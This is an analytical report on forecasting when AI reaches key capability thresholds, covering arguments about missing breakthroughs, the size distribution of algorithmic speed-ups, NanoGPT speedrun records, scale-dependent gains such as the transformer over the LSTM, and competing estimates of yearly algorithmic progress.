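The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance of less than three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of about five or less. He treats these waits as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI can increasingly help them.

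This formula is also a Pareto distribution, with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.25 and a starting point nine or sixteen years ago instead of 1945. These two choices account for most of the gap between a median within two decades and one after the year 3000. Lindy's law is easier to defend here because it amounts to a Poisson process whose rate is unknown. But it predicts the next major discovery, which may not be the one AI needs. If only half of all transformer-sized advances would meet that need, the time to a 25% chance of success doubles from three years to six.

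### The dispute over what is missing

In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky makes what he calls a wild guess that AI will become smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Suppose zero, one and two are equally likely, and the other numbers in the worked example are unchanged. The system then has a 63% chance of arriving at year 4, as soon as there is enough compute, and the expected arrival date is year 6.0. If it hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster can rule out zero breakthroughs, and the expected date moves to year 9.3. A forecaster who is unsure whether any breakthroughs are still needed should therefore expect either an early arrival or a long delay.

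Cotra thought that transformative AI probably needed no breakthrough. In her interview with Filan, she said her forecast assumes that researchers could work out how to train a transformative model within a few years if they had some amount of compute within her biological range today. Breakthroughs could bring transformative AI sooner, which was one reason her dates might be too late. She accepted that anyone who gives this assumption a 10% chance can't get more than a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from her model.

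Cotra reserved a 10% probability that every anchor would fail, and lowered it to 3% by 2100 as a rough allowance for breakthroughs. Keeping it at 10% reduced the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from about 80% to 70%, but had little effect on early dates. Removing ordinary algorithmic progress affected early dates more, reducing the chance by 2036 from about 20% to 12%.

She also mentioned a way to model breakthroughs directly, which she left out because it seemed complicated and she doubted that it mattered much. The probability that researchers know how to use a cheap route could rise over time, for example from 5% in 2020 to 50% in 2080 for training that takes only as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. An insight like this opens a cheaper route but leaves the expensive one available. With t_B for the time when compute suffices without the insight, the date becomes

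arrival date = the earlier of t_B and (the later of t_C and t_k)

Byrnes agrees with Cotra that breakthroughs aren't strictly required, because with enough compute, a computer could repeat the whole of animal evolution and eventually find an intelligent design. But he thinks researchers will find the missing insights long before anyone could afford this. Cotra's median estimate for the evolutionary route was 10⁴¹ operations, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, at about 10²³. Closing this gap of 18 orders of magnitude would take about 17 years at the essay's 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, or 32 years at the 3.6-fold growth of training compute alone. Neither rate could last that long without enormous improvements in hardware, because the cost would exceed the size of the world economy. Better methods for training language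 models also may not reduce the compute needed to simulate evolution.

Whether a breakthrough is strictly required matters little. Adding a compute-only route that opens at year 15 to the worked example moves the expected date only from 5.5 to 5.4 years. If the route opens at year 6, the expected date falls to 4.6 years. Cotra and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether brain-sized networks, trained by improved versions of current methods, would be enough. Cotra put most of her probability on such networks being enough, whereas Byrnes thinks language models will never reach general intelligence.

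Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet people used it to invent farming, science and computers. He concludes that a fairly simple "core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it. The cortex shows that a powerful learning algorithm is possible, but it doesn't rule out language models reaching the same abilities by another route, and Byrnes says he won't argue in the essay that they can't.

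A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* suggests that something is missing because language models don't acquire ideas independently, whereas children form the concept of a chair largely on their own and attach the word to it later. Another says his forecast depends heavily on whom he has spoken to last. After talking to people who think key ideas are missing, he expects superintelligence to take decades.

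Astral Codex Ten suggests that a missing insight might cause only a short delay, because labs have little reason to try a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If the improvement stops, they will try the many alternatives already available, and they will have the compute to scale up whichever works. The arrival rate would then rise just when the insight became the bottleneck. If it rose from 0.25 to 1 a year at year 4 in the worked example, the expected date would fall from 5.5 to 4.4 years. Byrnes would object that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's algorithm and still haven't found it.

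### Evidence up to late 2026

Steady progress alone can't show that AI already has every insight it needs. If a missing insight matters only for the last few abilities, AI will improve in much the same way with or without it until there is enough compute for those abilities. Progress is evidence against the view that an insight is missing mainly when it happens where supporters of that view predicted failure.

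Yudkowsky's guess has not been proven wrong so far, partly because it is so vague. Chain-of-thought reasoning arrived after his talk and might count as one of his two breakthroughs, but he gave no test for whether an advance is as large as the transformer. Cotra's premise looks stronger than it did in 2020, although her dates were too late. Forecasters who extrapolate current methods have also moved their dates earlier. Three months after releasing its model, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, including the one for the automated coder.

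Byrnes still expected a qualitatively different kind of AI in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026). In 2025 he had used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of how a valuable idea can remain undiscovered despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, however, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

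The original point still holds after the proof, since the problem had been open since 1859. But the proof does count against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain useful tools, like code editors, rather than become autonomous researchers. It doesn't meet his test for general intelligence, which is to found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check each step of a proof, while a new learning algorithm has to be tested with experiments.

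Even so, models that can find ideas mathematicians had failed to find for over a century can probably help look for a missing insight in AI. If their help doubled the arrival rate in the worked example to 0.5 a year, the expected date would move from 5.5 years away to 4.3, about three months after compute became sufficient.

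## How large algorithmic breakthroughs are

In the worked example, breakthroughs add 0.5 orders of magnitude on average, and larger ones are steadily less common. Real breakthroughs may follow a different distribution, and the chance of an early arrival depends largely on how often very large ones occur.

### Four possible distributions

A breakthrough's share of total progress is its log S divided by the sum of all the log S values, which makes it easy to misjudge how heavy a tail is. If S follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution starting at 1, for example, then

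P(S > s) = s^(−a)

If a is 1, one breakthrough in ten exceeds a factor of 10 and one in a hundred exceeds a factor of 100. The worked example uses this power law with a = 0.87, which makes the average of S infinite. But log₁₀ S follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.43/a, which isn't heavy-tailed, so over many breakthroughs no single one is likely to account for most of the orders of magnitude gained.

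A lognormal distribution for S has an even thinner tail, because log S then follows a bell curve. (The modeller has to cut off the lower part, since no lab would adopt a speed-up below 1.) A few breakthroughs can dominate a long record only if log S itself is heavy-tailed. It might follow a lognormal distribution, or a Pareto distribution with smallest value m:

P(log S > x) = (m/x)^α

The table compares the four options, all with a mean log S of 0.5. When log S follows a lognormal distribution, its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, and when it follows a Pareto distribution, α = 1.5.

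| Distribution | Median speed-up | Chance of more than 10-fold | Chance of more than 1,000-fold | Share of progress from the largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S lognormal, upper half only | 2.6 | 11% | 0.0002% | 15% |
| S Pareto (log S exponential) | 2.2 | 14% | 0.25% | 20% |
| log S lognormal | 2.0 | 12% | 1.1% | 26% |
| log S Pareto | 1.8 | 7% | 1.3% | 37% |

Tenfold breakthroughs are rarest under the distribution with the heaviest tail, so a forecaster can learn little about the tail by counting them. The distributions differ far more in how often they produce thousandfold breakthroughs, but seeing that difference might require a record of several hundred breakthroughs.

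In the worked example, the approximate standard deviation of the arrival date is 1.4 years with exponential log sizes. It is 1.7 years with lognormal log sizes and 1.3 years if S itself is lognormal. The formula fails for the Pareto distribution in the last row because its variance is infinite.

The share of progress that comes from the largest event is a useful check on real data. If n log sizes follow the same exponential distribution, the largest makes up, on average, a share of

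(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

If log S has an exponential distribution, the largest event's share of the total log S averages 29% for 10 events and 5% for 100. The chance that this share exceeds x is about n × (1 − x)^(n−1) for n events, when the result is small. If log S instead has a Pareto distribution with α below 1, the largest share doesn't shrink towards zero as the record gets longer. For α = 0.5, the total averages about twice the largest event, however many events there are.

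### Multipliers inside a lab

AI companies measure the size of their own discoveries but rarely publish the results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave rough figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds many "compute multipliers" of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and once in a while finds one of about 10. A compute multiplier is what this report calls a speed-up. A multiplier of 10 adds as many orders of magnitude as about 13 multipliers of 1.2.

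Amodei didn't say how often each size occurs, but he guessed that the total is about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, which may include gains from better hardware. Eight small multipliers a year would exceed that total on their own if they combined in full. If the three sizes contribute equally, a company would find about five small multipliers every two years, a medium one every 18 months and a large one every five years. The large ones would supply a third of the progress but 72% of the variance. The total variance would be 0.28 per year, close to the 0.25 in the worked example.

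These figures are round numbers from an essay about policy. Amodei used them to argue that DeepSeek-V3, a cheap and capable Chinese model, was an expected point on an existing trend. He put paradigm changes, such as the move to reasoning models, in a separate category and gave no multiplier for them, so the largest breakthroughs may be missing from his list.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed public record of algorithmic progress comes from a contest. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. By March 2026, according to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. The first record is the starting point, so there were 76 improvements, and the average speed-up was

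(45 / 1.43)^(1/76) = 1.046

or 4.6%. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists the early records. These are the five largest steps:

| Record | Main change | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes to the network's design and initial values | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 2 | Better learning rate and a new way to encode word positions | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
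| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention over long texts | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers and two smaller changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 3 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |

The distribution of log improvement sizes looks heavy-tailed. The four largest of the 76 improvements, about 5% of them, account for 40% of the progress in orders of magnitude, and the largest alone accounts for 11%. If all 76 log sizes came from one exponential distribution, the largest would be expected to account for 6.5%, and there would be only about a 1% chance of it accounting for at least 11%.

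But the steps also shrank over time. The first 20 improvements averaged 15% each, while the next 56 averaged 1.3%. Within the first 20, the largest step accounted for 14% of the progress, slightly less than the 18% expected from an exponential distribution. In the next 20 improvements, taken from a later copy of *Modded-NanoGPT*, the largest step accounted for 15%. The progress is concentrated in a few steps mainly because the early ones were larger, and neither group of 20 shows any sign of a heavy tail.

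The steps seem to have stopped shrinking, at least for a while. METR (2026) found that no step after about record 19 contributed more than 8%, and that the average proportional gain stayed steady from then until record 82 in April 2026. In June, Wang (2026) reported that AI-driven research had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a speed-up of 3%. A forecaster who fitted one distribution to the whole contest would expect too many large steps from now on.

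### What counts as one breakthrough

The size of a breakthrough depends on which changes are counted as one event. Muon has three entries in the table of records: its introduction, a set of improvements, and a change that spread its extra work across the chips. All three came within two weeks in October 2024, with speed-ups of 1.26×, 1.12× and 1.16×, or 1.63× combined. Counted as one event, Muon would be the largest step in the contest, with 14% of all progress.

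A separate experiment supports the larger figure. *modded nanogpt remixed* compares Adam, the usual rule for adjusting parameters, with Muon on a well-tuned standard network. Muon cut the training time from 10 minutes 15 seconds to 6 minutes 7 seconds, a speed-up of 1.68. The 1.26 in the record table comes from an early version of Muon on an early version of the network.

Other records combine unrelated changes. Record 5 combines four, each worth about 10% if they contributed equally. The apparent size of an advance also depends on how changes are grouped over time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a period in 2025 that could count as one 1.26-fold advance, but the table divides it into 16 records with an average improvement of 1.4%.

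In the breakthrough model, advances should count as separate breakthroughs only if they arrive independently, because several improvements that follow one discovery within weeks affect the forecast almost exactly like a single event. By this rule, Muon is one breakthrough, and the 16 records of 2025 are probably many.

A breakthrough in this sense doesn't have to be a new idea. METR graded each record by how non-obvious its idea was. Of the 31-fold total speed-up, shallow and moderate contributions together account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas, including Muon, account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Record 12, one of the largest steps, mostly consisted of adopting a newly released software library. An estimate based on famous ideas would miss most of this progress.

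### Failures, noise and small models

A list of records leaves out the attempts that failed. Two prolific contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers an entire search, including the failures. AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Their best result needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. When the rules required new ideas, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

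Failures matter more for the arrival rate than for the size of S, because a failed idea has no speed-up to include. Unreported small successes do affect the size distribution. Without them, the typical breakthrough looks larger than it is, so a forecaster who sets λ by dividing total progress by that size will predict too few breakthroughs and too wide a spread of dates.

Random variation can also make small speed-ups look larger than they are. Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, and a researcher who keeps the best of many runs will keep some lucky ones. When METR retested the improvements that two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to have found in the speedrun, the improvements disappeared. Measured times also depend on the contest's timing rules and software. Updates to both raised the time for record 21 from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes, about as much as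 two typical later records gained.

Research papers may be a worse source than speedruns, because authors can choose which comparisons to publish. Another contributor, varunneal, quotes Jordan as saying of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." In a speedrun, competitors have already tuned the method that a newcomer has to beat.

Leading AI models are far larger than the contest's model, and Jordan agrees that some of the contest's tricks probably won't work for them. When he scaled up the methods of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they matched an older baseline at 2.5 times lower cost. By then, the small model trained at least 3.4 times faster than its own baseline. The two comparisons aren't identical, but the gap suggests that part of the gain was specific to the small model. But developers have since used Muon to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

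Training time seems to be a good substitute for training compute here. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that, over the whole contest, everything besides reducing the number of operations sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1. A more serious limitation is that the rules fix the training data and, in practice, the size of the network. Some of the most valuable breakthroughs at the frontier would break the rules or make no difference to a model this small.

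In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson reports that his team tested three techniques on a model with 165 million parameters and got a combined speed-up of about 3.5-fold. He estimates that advances which need large amounts of compute, such as the transformer, give speed-ups of 10-fold to 50-fold or more and account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The percentage depends on the units, though. If progress is measured in orders of magnitude, a 50-fold advance accounts for 76% of the total when combined with a 3.5-fold one, and a 10-fold advance accounts for 65%.

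### Records on machine-learning benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, provide many more series than one contest. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They also studied 1,731 world records in video-game speedrunning, where players try to finish a game as fast as possible. For the benchmarks, they converted error rates to log-odds, a scale on which halving a small error rate always counts for about the same. They then modelled the size of the improvement number t:

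log(size) = α + β × log(t) + random error

Each benchmark has its own α. The average β was −0.57, so the fourth improvement on a benchmark is typically a little less than half the size of the first. The random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1. The sizes are therefore lognormal around a falling trend, much like the distribution in the third row of the table of distributions.

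At any point in a series, the middle 95% of possible improvements covers a 54-fold range of sizes. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one improvement in 50 is ten times the size of recent ones. The data fit this reasonably well, since about 2% of the model's errors exceeded a factor of 7.4, as expected from a bell curve. The model also forecast the last improvement on each benchmark with an average error of about 11%, compared with 17% for a forecast of no change.

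The comparison uses a logarithmic scale, so "ten times the size" doesn't mean a tenfold speed-up. If the same pattern held for speed-ups, an event ten times the size of a 4.6% improvement would be a speed-up of 1.57 times, and one ten times the size of a doubling would be a speed-up of about 1,000 times. A forecaster can't use the study's ratio to estimate how often very large breakthroughs occur without a separate estimate of the typical size.

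The evidence about the extreme tail is also thin, since 2% of the 967 improvements used to fit the model is only about 20 events. Many benchmark records come from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so the improvement sizes combine the effects of compute and algorithms, which the breakthrough model treats separately.

The same study does support the idea that breakthroughs build on one another. In the benchmark and video-game data, the gaps between records stay constant or grow slowly. They would grow much faster if every attempt were an independent draw from a fixed distribution. A result in the top 10% would then take about 10 more attempts to beat, and the new record would be in the top 5% on average, so the next would take about 20. Erdil and Sevilla prove that the gaps would grow by a factor of about 2.7 per record in the long run. At that pace, the 77th record in the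 NanoGPT contest would have taken around 10³³ attempts.

### Jumps in other technologies

Longer histories could contain kinds of rare events that did not occur in a decade of AI research. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), from the research group AI Impacts, examined 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly caused jumps of more than 100 years, and another five clearly caused jumps of 10 to 100 years.

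Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. At the earlier exponential rate, that increase would have taken over 5,000 years.

Large jumps accounted for 16% of all progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because Grace and her colleagues looked for trends that might contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. AlexNet, often credited with starting the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

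This measure of size can't be used directly in an AI forecast because it depends on how fast the technology was already improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a tenfold speed-up equals only about two years of progress, and a jump of a hundred years would need a speed-up of about 10⁴⁸. Even the transformer was worth less than two years of algorithmic progress, according to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*. AI could therefore have very disruptive breakthroughs without a large discontinuity by this definition.

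Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the historical trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. A large breakthrough in AI may therefore be followed by faster progress. The basic model doesn't capture this because it draws the arrival and size of each breakthrough independently.

In the other pattern, gradual improvement produces a jump when it passes a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. Once they could, in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold. An AI ability could appear just as suddenly, with no jump in algorithmic efficiency, if several gradual improvements have to reach a minimum level before the system works.

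### Uneven progress across algorithms and research papers

Algorithms outside AI have improved very unevenly. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2022), Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers, and grouped algorithms into families by the problem they solve, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in radically different ways. In a fuller 2021 paper with the same title, they found that for problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families had improved at least as much as hardware.

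Some algorithmic gains are enormous. One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The number of steps grew with the cube of the list's length in early methods, but grows only in proportion to the length in the best ones. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) reports that this is a trillion-fold gain for a list of a million numbers, while hardware improved about 30,000-fold over the same 30 years. For a list of a hundred numbers, the gain is only 10,000-fold.

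These figures compare different problems, so they don't directly give the distribution of successive breakthroughs on one problem. They do show why a few famous cases are a poor guide, as Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings* notes about its own 113 families. Training an AI model also combines many computations, which limits the benefit of improving any one of them. If one step uses 20% of the compute, removing it completely gives a speed-up of only 1.25x, so even a trillion-fold improvement in one step can be a small breakthrough for the whole system.

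Robin Hanson proposed measuring the lumpiness of AI research with citations instead of speed-ups. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, he argued that a field with unusually large advances should have an unusually uneven distribution of citations, because other researchers will cite those advances heavily. He expected machine learning to look much like other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field by this measure, and that most innovation consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones. Bergal (2019) reports that he concluded advanced AI was unlikely to arrive without a lot of warning.

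The test can show at most that AI is no lumpier than other fields. In every field, a few papers collect a large share of the citations, so AI could be no lumpier than usual and still have large breakthroughs. Citations also measure attention, which may have little to do with speed-ups. A widely used dataset can collect thousands of citations without making training any more efficient, and a lab may never publish its most valuable multiplier.

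### Fitting the tail

The evidence about typical sizes barely constrains how often very large breakthroughs occur. The benchmark records suggest that log S is lognormal with a spread of 1. If the median S is 1.2, Amodei's small multiplier, and breakthroughs together produce his fourfold yearly growth, companies would find about 4.6 breakthroughs a year, but a speed-up above 10 only once in about 39 years. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that tenfold multipliers turn up once in a while.

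Raising the spread to 1.5 shortens the wait for a speed-up above 10 to about nine years, which fits his description better. But it also makes speed-ups above 1,000 happen about once in 50 years instead of once in about 1,600. Nobody has reported an algorithmic advance of that size in AI training, and a decade or two of data can't rule out either rate. A forecaster could run the simulation with both spreads, and again with speed-ups capped at about 100. If the chance of an early arrival differs much between these runs, that chance depends mainly on an assumption about events nobody has observed.

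## Speed-ups that grow with the amount of compute

In the basic model, a breakthrough adds the same log S at any amount of compute. This is right for a method that halves the compute needed at every scale. But a few of the most important advances in language models seem to save a small share of the compute in small training runs and a much larger share in large ones, so their speed-ups keep growing for years after the discovery as training runs get larger.

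### Two scaling curves

The transformer replaced an older network design, long short-term memory (LSTM), in most language models after 2017. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at many sizes and fitted a curve to each one's loss, which is its average error at predicting the next piece of text:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

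Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by 14% for the LSTM and by 19% for the transformer.

With 10¹⁶ operations, the transformer reaches a loss of 4.72. The LSTM needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to match it, so the transformer's speed-up is 14. With 10²² operations, the same transformer algorithm reaches a loss of 2.73. The LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations to match that, so the speed-up is 1,300.

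In general, if the old method's reducible loss is a × C^(−α) and the new one's is b × C^(−β), then

S(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^s, where s = β/α − 1

C is the compute the new method uses. If the two exponents are equal, s is zero and S is a fixed factor, as in the basic model. Here s is 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the speed-up. The fitted curves cross at about 3 × 10¹² operations, and the transformer would be the worse design in a smaller training run.

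### Tracing a 22,000-fold gain

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component back to an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

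| Newer component | Replaces | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main computation | The same step afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

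The gains also overlapped. Four changes separate a modern transformer from a 2017-style one, and their individual speed-ups multiply to 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33 (or 2.7 when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves). For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. On a log scale, overlap removed a third of the gain implied by the product, close to the 30% tried in the worked example. One likely reason is that the components of each design suit one another, so reverting one does more damage than its share of the combined gain.

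The team couldn't test some improvements well at this size, including better data and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Adding published estimates for these raises the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

Most of the rest came from the scaling experiments. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The modern and 2017-style transformers had nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, and the choice between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent made little difference to the slope. Only the LSTM's curve was clearly flatter. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

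The other scale-dependent advance corrected a mistake about how to use extra compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of it on a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the network and its training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule that researchers call Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the speed-up from switching to this rule. The formula gives almost no speed-up at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and a factor of more than 40 at 10²⁵. The mistake may have lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs got large.

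The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

| Source | Speed-up | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything scale-independent | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two advances between 2017 and 2023 account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, and the difference could come from better data, innovations nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation.

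Those errors could be large, because the experiments stop around 10¹⁷ operations and the result depends on extending straight lines by about five orders of magnitude. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less time learning to train large LSTMs than large transformers, and better tuning might make the LSTM's curve steeper. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows looks well supported, at least over the range tested, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

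A smaller study by Josephson's team for Epoch AI is consistent with this. The team reported a combined 3.5-fold speed-up from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, all of which help small models. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use and is relied on in large models, did not speed up training of the small model tested. But the team tested only one model size and took its 10-fold to 50-fold range for the transformer from published work. FlashAttention also shortens training without reducing the number of operations, so part of the 3.5-fold speed-up may not be a saving in training compute.

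### Progress relative to what?

Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and discovers nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' algorithmic efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because their advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and compute for notable models grows about fourfold a year. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would stay constant at a factor of 2.

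The second figure is based on the assumption that the mixture-of-experts advantage is the same at all scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found the advantage grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

The choice of reference affects forecasts because the capability threshold T is also defined relative to a reference. Cotra's threshold, for example, assumes 2020 methods, which already included the transformer. Combining this threshold with a historical rate measured against LSTMs counts the transformer twice. If compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the transformer's slope adds 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to the measured rate. If algorithms appear to add 0.48 orders of magnitude a year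 (a factor of 3) and the threshold is five orders of magnitude away, removing that 0.2 delays the forecast by at least a year.

### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Ho later collected estimates of yearly progress for Epoch AI, including ones from 2025 studies by Ho himself, by Scher, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The studies use two methods. One is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. The other is to fit a statistical model that predicts ability from compute and release date.

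| Estimate | Factor a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's own best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 16 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

A factor of 3 a year could come from a steady flow of discoveries, or from a few old discoveries and a lot of new compute. A simple statistical model has trouble distinguishing these because compute has grown over time. One of Byrnes's commenters points out that Ho's 2024 data include many models of different sizes from after 2018, which should help to separate the two in principle, though the results would be very noisy. Whitfill also objects that the model assumes all labs have equally good methods at any given time. If the labs with the most compute also have the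 best algorithms, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

The higher estimates mostly measure catch-up, meaning how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one's ability. They can be very erratic. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute, which naively implies progress of 5¹², or 240 million-fold, a year. Catch-up can also include distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Distillation doesn't help build a model more capable than any existing teacher, so a catch-up rate probably overstates A in a forecast of the most capable systems.

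Ho finds it hard to reconcile his guess of tenfold progress a year with the changes in algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. He doubts that the differences in design can explain such a large gain and suspects that better data and scale-dependence explain most of it. But when he wrote in early 2026, capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependence can't easily explain that improvement, though better data might.

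### Byrnes's account and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, the learning algorithm itself has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the apparent progress to better data, methods for handling long texts, and optimization for particular hardware. Hardware optimization takes a lot of work, but its gains are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. He also suspects that Amodei's estimate of fourfold progress a year includes some double counting. If a company buys more chips, sees its utilization fall from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60%, the work looks like a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the new chips are already in the compute total.

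Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did seven years earlier. He suggests that the reduction could come from cheaper hardware (6×), the learning algorithm (5×), optimization (2.5×) and data (8×). These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account was possible, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

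One commenter collected published utilization figures, which were 30% on a single chip in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in large training runs from 2022 to 2025. Utilization therefore changed less than twofold in six years, so optimization has mostly kept up with larger clusters. The same commenter objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and that the Muon optimizer alone is worth about 2×. A member of the team replied that the paper deliberately stops in mid-2023, before many of these appeared. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10×.

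The commenter also noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter offered this as evidence that large algorithmic gains are possible without distillation. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on 20 times as much text from books. Gopher is also older than both families, so it is an odd example of progress over time.

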